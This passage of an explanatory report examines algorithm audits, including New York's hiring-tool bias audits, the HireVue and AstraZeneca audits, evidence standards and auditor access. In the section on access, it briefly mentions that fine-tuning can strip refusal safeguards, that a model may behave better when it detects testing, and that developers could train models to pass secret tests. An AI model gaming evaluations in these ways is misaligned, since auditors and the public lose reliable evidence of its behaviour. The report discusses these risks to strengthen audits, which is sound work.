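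For example, suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 were selected, and 100 women, of whom 40 were selected, which gives women a ratio of 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60 per cent, and the ratio would rise to 1.20. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere between 0.53 and 1.20 when the audit reports 0.80.

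Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of missing people. In 70 per cent of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers admit is extreme. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent. The lower figure seems more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the rules don't require.

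Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. An audit of random scores will usually find no bias, because the scores are unrelated to race, and applicants learn nothing about the tool from it.

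Even the definition of the impact ratio caused trouble. No group's rate can be higher than the highest, yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above one. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the highest rate belonged to a group too small to include. (The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in practice often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.)

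Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86 per cent of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 per cent, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, though the law doesn't require that information.

Some vendors and auditors still drew large conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", in a public summary that didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. Clients with bad results may have stopped using the tool or didn't publish them, but readers can't tell whether that is the reason.

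### The auditors' side

Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that carry out these audits. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors struggled to get the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the rules were vague enough that a dishonest firm could pick whichever data and method gave the best result.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists some gaps in the rules. They don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures, or how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, including what recruiters do, such as reading only the first page.

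The required figures are simple enough for software to produce. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do this. Automation should make audits cheaper, and it would remove some of the errors that Gerchick and colleagues found, such as selection rates that didn't match the numbers in the same table. The use of software also suggests that the law requires little judgement from the auditor, although somebody still has to check whether the data describe the employer publishing them.

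### Why so few employers published

Three explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies.

The most charitable explanation is that many employers don't use such tools. The law itself may have discouraged some. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers in the city had begun to avoid them altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. However, Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because such software often includes automated screening but a company can use it for little more than storing applications.

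Another possibility is that employers use the tools but have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The law's definition of a covered tool makes this easy, because an employer can say that a recruiter considers the score along with everything else, and an outsider can't find out how much the score counted. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which a missing report could mean that the employer broke the law, uses no covered tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. They therefore don't treat missing reports as proof that employers are breaking the law. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues' analysis of public comments on the draft rules showed how industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

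The third explanation is that employers expected no consequences for not publishing an audit. Publishing one brings legal risk as well as the auditor's fee, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low impact ratio against the company. An employer that publishes nothing avoids that risk but could be fined, though the chance of a fine is close to zero if nobody checks for compliance.

The clearest evidence comes from employers that had already published a report. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The narrow definition can't easily explain this drop, because these employers had already treated their tools as covered. Some may have stopped using the tool, and some may have published after the search ended in early November 2024. But if even half of the missing 12 were still using the tool without a new audit, the lapse rate would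 be high among the companies most willing to comply.

Weak enforcement probably explains more than the other two, because it leaves no way to check either of them. An agency that asked employers which tools they use, and watched a recruiter use them, could soon tell whether an employer had no tool or was interpreting the rules in its own favor.

### What the city did to enforce the law

The city rarely asked employers about their compliance. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work. The agency took what she called an "education-first approach" and waited for complaints, but received few.

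In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, it concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a more detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which did the audits for a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so the firm stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The two accounts agree on the main findings.

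The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

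The gap between one and 17 is large, but the 17 are potential violations, and several may belong to the same company. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how closely DCWP read the audits, but it doesn't cover the far larger number of employers that never published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had few ways of finding any. Applicants seldom know whether a tool ranked them, and most of the Comptroller's callers couldn't get a complaint through.

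DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, train staff, strengthen its reviews of bias audits, check whether employers renew them each year, and use interviews and demonstrations in investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had listed. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints does little to detect violations by employers that tell no one they use a tool.

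### What changed in 2026

The agency has changed a good deal since then, but the rules seem to have stayed the same. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still showed no new rule. The City Council has passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change the audit.

Samuel Levine became commissioner at the start of the year, coming from the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In May he told the council that DCWP had the budget for a record 561 staff, though it employed 409. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) lists settlements and legal actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a used-car dealer and several employment agencies, but describes none of them as a case under Local Law 144.

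That may change. In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws. In November the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing software and chatbots now. DCWP's new research and analytics division also gives it more capacity for complex investigations than it had under Mayuga.

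The most useful case the city could bring would be against an employer that has published nothing, because someone would then have to decide how much a recruiter can rely on a score before the law applies. Employers have so far been deciding that for themselves. A fine for a badly written audit would mostly teach companies to write better summaries or take them down.

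## Who decides what an audit covers?

Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the bias audit law applies to their software. A law can set part of an audit's scope, as New York's did by requiring comparisons only by sex and race. The company and the auditor usually agree on the rest in their contract, before the auditor has seen much evidence.

### Six ways to leave something out

Setting an audit's scope involves at least six choices, and any one of them can make the audit uninformative even if every statement in the report is true. The examples below are invented variations on the supermarket's ranking software.

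| Choice | What the auditor could truthfully report | What the reader wouldn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The March version met every criterion | The vendor replaced it in April |
| Uses | The software ranked women and men evenly for store-manager jobs | The chain also uses it to rank cashiers, and hires far more of them |
| Harms | Women and men had equal selection rates | The software let applicants see one another's home addresses |
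| Affected groups | There was no gap by sex or race | Most applicants with foreign qualifications landed near the bottom |
| Period | There was no gap from January to June | A gap opened in October, when the chain hired for Christmas |
| Human decisions | The software put equal shares of women and men on a first page | Recruiters invited more of the men |

The last row can make the biggest difference. Suppose the software puts 20 per cent of each sex on the first page, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If recruiters then invite half of those men and a quarter of those women, 10 per cent of all the men and 5 per cent of all the women get an interview. The ratio for the whole process is 0.50. Applicants experience only the whole process, although a vendor can reasonably say that it doesn't control recruiters.

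A vendor with many models also has to settle which ones the auditor sees, and if it picks them itself, it can pick its best. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends a random sample, drawn separately from each type of model if necessary. The academics who audited pymetrics came close to this. They examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, and didn't tell the company in advance what they would do.

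Some audits also do not cover whether the technology makes sense in the first place. Software that scores people's character from their faces could give every group the same average score and still be worthless. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Tech Monitor that audits can legitimise harmful technologies by distracting from the assumptions behind them.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the limits of an evaluation, including the version tested, anything deliberately excluded and any shortage of time or money. This would help readers spot a narrow scope, but it wouldn't widen it.

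### From a principle to a pass condition

The scope determines what the auditor examines, and the criteria determine what counts as a pass. In Lam and colleagues' "criterion audit", an independent outsider checks a system against a published list of conditions drawn from a law or standard, and the system complies only if it meets all of them.

The conditions for New York's law come from the legal text and from first-hand experience of testing. For example, the law requires selection rates, which are meaningless until someone defines "selected", so one criterion requires the company to define a positive outcome. Its more specific requirements are that the company justify the definition, list the settings that users can change and show which of them affect the outcome.

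Most of these criteria require a company to define, disclose or justify something, and few require a particular result. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify that group's disadvantage. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could therefore pass if the auditor accepted the explanation. The explanation may be a good one, such as a licence that the job legally requires, but the verdict in these cases depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

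A principle with no statistic attached is harder to turn into criteria. Suppose the supermarket's vendor adds a timed online test, and the chain's policy states that the tool must be fair to disabled applicants. The chain probably can't calculate an impact ratio for disabled people to use as the criterion. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), its report on HireVue, notes that employers often don't collect data on disability and that it is hard to infer. Some applicants don't get a score at all. According to a HireVue help page, some customers let candidates answer video questions in sign language, but the software doesn't score those interviews. A ratio could also hide a barrier that affects only blind applicants, because it pools them with people who have quite different disabilities.

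So the auditor starts by asking how the test could be unfair. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may take longer to give the same answers. Some other applicants can't take the test in any form. The auditor and the chain could write a criterion for each problem.

| Criterion | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Taking longer because of a disability must not lower an applicant's rank | Take 200 past applications that reached a first page, add half again to each recorded time, leave the answers alone and rerun the ranking for each one | No more than four of the 200 drop off the first page |
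| An applicant who can't take the test must get another way to compete | Trace every request from the past year, and send ten more from invented applicants | The chain answered each request within five working days and before it filled the job |

The first test needs no data on disability. It changes only the time, so any fall in rank must come from that change. If the chain thinks speed matters in a store manager, it has to argue for that openly. Someone also had to choose the limit of four, and disabled applicants might well have chosen zero.

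Neither test would detect the people who saw the timer and gave up. ORCAA reported a similar problem at HireVue, where some groups seemed more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. HireVue's data couldn't show who had dropped out before starting.

A criterion can also be precise but nearly useless. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a vendor has a written accessibility policy, but the vendor could write one in an afternoon without making its product more accessible.

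### What ORCAA examined and what HireVue announced

HireVue's software scored job applicants on recorded video interviews and psychometric games. ORCAA audited it in April and May 2020, and HireVue released the results in January 2021.

The audit covered only a set of ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. The software scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as adaptability and drive. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict things like an applicant's future sales or performance reviews at a particular employer. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which doesn't show whether high scorers turn out to be good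 at the job.

ORCAA describes its audit of HireVue as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. It then ranked their concerns and listed the steps HireVue planned to take. According to Brookings, ORCAA worked from documents and did not analyse HireVue's data or models itself. ORCAA also accepted the company's word about which steps were complete.

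In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" and that the audit was not comprehensive. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement to see those qualifications.

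In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue pointed out that it had made the report available and that the press release named the specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. She also said the chosen assessment overlapped substantially with the ones most candidates take. ORCAA's report supports part of this account, confirming that ORCAA had urged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case. HireVue had also commissioned a separate audit from an organisational psychologist, which considered evidence on fairness and test bias.

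The assessment may well have been typical of HireVue's ready-made products, so calling it "representative" wasn't necessarily false. But a reader of the press release would probably have taken the word to mean typical of HireVue's business, which ORCAA had specifically declined to say. ORCAA shares some of the responsibility, because its first finding was a broad, quotable sentence and the limits on it were elsewhere in the report.

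Critics also questioned whether this was an audit. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, called reports like those on HireVue and pymetrics "a consulting gig". That description seems fair for much of ORCAA's work on HireVue, which produced a list of improvements, but less fair for the pymetrics audit, in which the auditors examined source code and data.

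### AstraZeneca's audit of its own principles

The drug company AstraZeneca published five principles for its use of AI in November 2020. They call for AI that is private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later, the company hired a large professional services firm to assess how far it had adopted them.

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). They disclose as a limitation that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate.

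The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked at selected projects in more depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but they didn't test any AI system or review its code or data. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" and complained that the auditors were checking only basic assumptions and paperwork.

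Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because reviewing processes requires less access to trade secrets than reviewing code, and it can improve systems that the company hasn't built yet. The prospect of the audit also led managers to discuss the principles with their teams. But Mökander and Floridi concede that this kind of audit can't verify an AI system's effects on people. An auditor could confirm that AstraZeneca had a procedure for checking fairness without learning whether any of its systems were fair.

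The hardest part was deciding what counted as AI. The company's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

Mökander describes three ways to decide which systems to cover. A "switch" either includes or excludes each system, a "ladder" sorts systems by risk, and a "matrix" classifies them along several dimensions. AstraZeneca combined the first two. It listed examples of what was in and out of scope, then graded the systems in scope as low, medium or high risk. An automated test that helps to assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial was in scope because it affects people, but a statistical test that a researcher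 runs while analysing data was not.

Staff find examples easier to apply than a definition, but the examples didn't give the company a full list of its AI systems. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, the auditors therefore depended on the business to choose which projects to examine in depth. Nothing suggests that managers hid the bad ones, but an auditor who sees only the projects the auditee selected can't tell whether the others are similar.

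The audit also could not fully cover systems bought from suppliers. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, and the auditors could ask about the data used in systems the company had built. But neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company with stricter rules for its own systems than for those it buys may end up outsourcing its riskiest projects.

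### Following a policy and having a good one

AstraZeneca's auditors asked whether the company was following its principles. Whether those principles were good enough is a separate question, and readers can easily confuse the two when they see that a company "passed an ethics audit". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. The paper is about AI developers' policies for preventing catastrophes, but the distinction applies to any policy.

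Suppose the supermarket chain's policy says that a manager must approve every rejection. The software left 820 of the 1,000 applicants off the first page, and the logs show that a manager approved all 820 rejections. The manager did so with one click on "approve all", which complies with the policy because it doesn't require anyone to read the applications. An auditor asked only about compliance would have to pass the chain.

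Compliance reviews are still useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and staff may tell an outsider about problems they haven't reported to their bosses. The company has also already written the standard for a compliance review. An adequacy review needs one from elsewhere, such as a law, an industry norm or the auditor's own judgement, and the company can dispute any of these.

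If auditors check only whether a company keeps its own commitments, the company has a reason to promise less. One of AstraZeneca's commitments reads "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can find evidence that staff tried, but the company could meet this commitment with poor datasets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the largest AI developers to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies.

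### Narrow audits and wider ones

The first argument for a narrow scope is that audits take time and money. AstraZeneca's audit took 2,000 hours even though it included no technical tests, and Lam and colleagues point out that many organisations use dozens or hundreds of algorithms. Homewood and colleagues add that some costs of a review are the same whatever its scope, so even a narrow review may be too expensive for a small company.

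Narrow audits are also easier to compare. An auditor can answer a narrow question like "Is the impact ratio for women at least 0.80?" with a clear yes or no, but can't do that for a broad one like "Is this software ethical?"

Brundage and colleagues object that a narrow audit makes it easier to commit what they call an abstraction error, which is testing one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge and to set their own criteria. Verma and colleagues also consider broad audits more complete, because such audits can reveal the causes of a harmful result as well as the result itself.

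ORCAA's audit of HireVue provides one of the better arguments for a wider scope. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score, because they contained too little speech to analyse. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this share differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". An auditor who compared only the software's scores would have missed this, since it hadn't scored those videos. HireVue closed the gap by having the software score short answers too. It's unclear whether this helped the candidates, because a person no longer judges those answers.

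If auditors can widen the scope, the company can't predict the bill, and an auditor paid by the hour earns more by finding more to examine. Lam and colleagues also warn that a very broad audit requirement may be too weak to force any change, while a very restrictive one can turn the audit into a checklist.

A sensible compromise would be a minimum scope that the company can't reduce, plus a fixed amount of time for the auditor to spend on anything that looks wrong. The auditor could report the extra findings separately, so readers could still compare the main verdict with other companies' verdicts.

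### Who gets asked

The people an AI system is most likely to harm have the most reason to want a wide audit, but they seldom help set its scope. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reports that a system's developers took part in 46.6 per cent of the audits it reviewed, people in policy roles in 17.2 per cent and managers in 10.3 per cent. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends directly involving the people most likely to be harmed.

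ORCAA consulted outsiders more than most auditors do. Its report names organisations that spoke for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA interviewed job candidates too. But ORCAA and HireVue defined the use case before they interviewed outsiders. The outsiders could raise any concern about the early-career assessments, but it was too late to ask for an audit of the custom ones.

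AstraZeneca consulted executives, senior developers, heads of business areas, academics and industry experts when it drafted its principles. Mökander and Floridi don't mention patients among them, although some of the company's AI systems help to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. Lam and colleagues' criteria require a company to assess risks from the perspectives of the people affected, but its staff could do this without speaking to any of them.

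*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society groups are vital, and that EU law does too little to support them. These auditors can choose their own scope. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, didn't need Microsoft's permission to test its software on darker-skinned women. But outside auditors can examine only what they can access. Nobody outside HireVue could have counted the videos its software set aside.

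## What evidence does an auditor need, and how much is enough?

An auditor a company invites in can see far more than an outsider, but most of what they see comes from the company. Accountants have the same problem and have written detailed rules about it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets those rules for auditors of listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires evidence to be both "sufficient" and "appropriate".

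### Enough evidence, and good enough

An auditor needs sufficient evidence, which means more of it when the risk of error is higher and less when its quality is better. The evidence must also be appropriate, which means relevant to the claim and reliable. An accurate test of the March version of a hiring tool is reliable, but it isn't relevant to a claim about the version in use in October.

The PCAOB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. An auditor who uses the company's own data has to test whether the data are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, twenty managers saying that recruiters read every application is little more evidence than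 one manager saying so, if all twenty learned it from the same training slide.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the yearly audits of the largest online platforms, sets a similar standard. It also requires auditors to run tests wherever they have reasonable doubts about compliance and to choose their samples without interference from the company. Neither set of rules gives a minimum number of tests or interviews, so the auditor has to decide when to stop.

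An auditor of the supermarket's ranking software could collect at least seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | What the chain intends | Whether anyone does it |
| Interviews | How staff understand the work, and where to look next | Whether their account is accurate |
| Development records | Which data and choices went into the software | How the finished software behaves |
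| Logs | What the software and the recruiters did, and when | Anything that nobody logged |
| Outcome data | Who got through and who didn't | Why, or who gave up before applying |
| The auditor's own tests | How this version responds to the chosen inputs | How it responds to inputs that nobody tried |
| Accounts from affected people | Harms that the chain never thought to record | How common those harms are |

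Interviews take little effort and often lead the auditor to the real problem, as when the supermarket's auditor learned that recruiters opened only the first page. But under the PCAOB's standard, interviews with company staff alone are not enough to conclude that a control works. Watching people work is better evidence, although they may behave differently when observed. A recruiter who normally stops at page one may well read page three with an auditor at the next desk, so the auditor would need the logs to see what happens the rest of the year.

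Complaints can reveal harms that don't show up in the data, such as a timer that made disabled applicants give up. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that a tool is harmless, because applicants may not know it was used. In New York, few applicants could tell that a tool had ranked them.

### What a policy proves

A written policy is evidence of what an organization intended, but practice can fall well short of it. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, found such a gap when it audited the country's tax office, which uses AI for tasks such as assessing the risk that taxpayers aren't complying with the law.

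From January 2022, the tax office required an ethics assessment for every new or significantly changed data project, including AI. By August 2024, 32 of the 43 AI models it had built and was using (74 per cent) had no completed data ethics assessment. The 43 included 21 models that weren't new when the rule began. Of the 22 newer models, 12 (55 per cent) had no completed assessment. This lower figure is better evidence, because the tax office can't say that the rule didn't apply to those models.

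An auditor can make this comparison without technical access, using a list of the models in use and the finished assessments. The tax office could have made it too. Its data ethics team kept a register of assessments but didn't monitor whether staff had completed them as required. The tax office also went two years without reviewing its cloud provider's regular reports on security controls.

ANAO's audit covered governance, and the Auditor-General wrote that the office was still developing the ability to test AI tools more deeply. The audit found missing assessments, but whether a model's assessment was completed doesn't show whether the model treated taxpayers fairly.

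### Records that an auditor can trust

Verma and colleagues call an AI system auditable if an independent person can check it systematically against set standards. They distinguish auditable from explainable. Suppose nobody can explain why the supermarket's software ranked one applicant above another. An auditor can still check the software if the vendor kept each version, the applications it received and the rankings it produced, because the auditor can then rerun the rankings. A simple scoring formula that anyone could explain would be harder to audit if nobody recorded whom it scored.

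Developers often skip documentation. According to Verma and colleagues, many consider it slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't require these logs to be tamper-evident, which weakens them as proof. In one common kind of tamper-evident log, each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. But the chain can't reveal events that were never logged. If the software never logged the applicants it rejected, the chain will be intact and the log will still be useless for measuring bias.

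Auditors also need evidence that their own tools work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a review of the UK's six largest audit firms, conducted by the Financial Reporting Council. The review found no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality.

### How much of the system the auditor sees

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what the auditor can examine.

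| Access | What the auditor can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Test sets and attempts to trick the system |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible answers | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) | Attacks guided by the model's internals, study of how it works, further training |
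| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing a problem to its cause and choosing better tests |

A company can give outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the other way round.

With black-box access, an auditor looking for rare failures has to guess a lot. For example, the auditor could alter pictures at random to see which ones an image classifier mislabels. An auditor who has the weights can find failures much faster by calculating how a small change to each pixel would change the output, altering the pixels that matter most, and repeating.

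White-box access also lets the auditor train the model a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid these safeguards. Such a test shows what the model could do if somebody stole or modified it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for pandering in its answers. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can also check whether its internal state differs between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. Finding no difference would suggest that the model doesn't treat the two groups differently, but the auditor's method may have missed a difference, and Casper and colleagues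 admit that these methods are imperfect.

Outside-the-box access can reveal a bad decision before anyone sees its effects. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's ranking algorithm, around 2017, gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked the company to justify them before then.

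Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. The auditor therefore has to query the finished model to learn what it does, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Black-box access also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can use the same tests on many systems.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. An impact ratio concerns only who gets selected, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor also knows what the real applicants are like. Queries are much weaker evidence for the claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, since a harmful answer may appear only in response to a question nobody thought to ask. The auditor also learns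 little from queries if customers use a different version, or if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

Most outside evaluators of the largest AI models get only the access ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that these evaluators get days rather than weeks, and often can't verify what the developer tells them about the model.

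### Secrecy, privacy and security

In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code alone is indeed limited evidence, because much of what a trained model does depends on its weights, but that is a reason to give auditors access to more than the code.

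Privacy is a harder objection, since an auditor who checks decisions about individuals has to handle their personal data. EU data protection law requires this to be necessary and proportionate, but lawmakers can grant access when they consider it necessary. The European Commission's rules entitle the platforms' auditors to access all the data they need, including personal data, as well as the company's staff, premises and IT systems.

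The security objection is strongest for the most capable models, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deep access while the weights stay on the company's servers:

- The auditor works in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- The auditor works remotely, through an interface that runs white-box tests but doesn't allow anyone to copy the weights.
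- The auditor develops tests on a mock model with mock data, and then submits them to be run on the real one.

Contracts and professional penalties would discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could lower the risk of leaks by auditors to about that posed by the company's own employees, who already know its secrets and whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Secure rooms are harder to arrange across borders. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) prefers on-site work but considers it unfeasible for now, because governments may see foreign evaluators as spies and no international body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear power. Remote access has other risks, such as an evaluator falling for a phishing email or leaving a password in an unsecured folder. Encryption that would let an evaluator run calculations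 on data without seeing it is far from ready for large language models. These problems should not stop an auditor from examining the supermarket's software, because a locked meeting room would probably be secure enough for that.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. If the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them and train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure access protect the developer's model but neglect the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer chip, to protect both. So far the trial has covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

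If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide claims. An auditor draws 300 past claims at random, works out the right answer to each, and finds that the software got all 300 right.

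If the software were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, its chance of getting all 300 claims right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about one in twenty. Worse software would pass this test less often. An auditor who finds no errors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, which could still mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a million.

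The true rate of wrong decisions may be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests can't show that. When no test fails, an auditor can estimate the upper limit on the rate by dividing three by the number of tests. To lower that limit to 100 wrong decisions in a million, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The limit is much looser for small groups. If only six of the 300 claims came from blind people, the software could be wrong in 39 per cent of blind people's claims and still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all six right.

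The calculation also depends on how the claims were chosen. It fails if the agency picked 300 easy ones, which is why the European Commission's rules require samples that represent the whole audit period, any changes to the service and, where appropriate, groups such as children and minorities. It also fails if the auditor reruns the same 300 claims after the agency has corrected the mistakes found in them. A perfect second result would show only that the agency fixed the mistakes it knew about, so the auditor needs new claims.

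Random samples suit claims about ordinary use, but they are poor evidence that a chatbot resists people who try to trick it, because those people don't choose their words at random. To test that claim, auditors need to try to trick the chatbot. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors begin with a clearly defined claim rather than with whatever test is available.

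### When a gap may be luck

Small numbers cause a different problem for bias audits. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 40 women (25 per cent) and 15 of 40 men (37.5 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

To see how much of this could be luck, the auditor can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual method uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.405 here. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

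√(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/15 − 1/40) = 0.342

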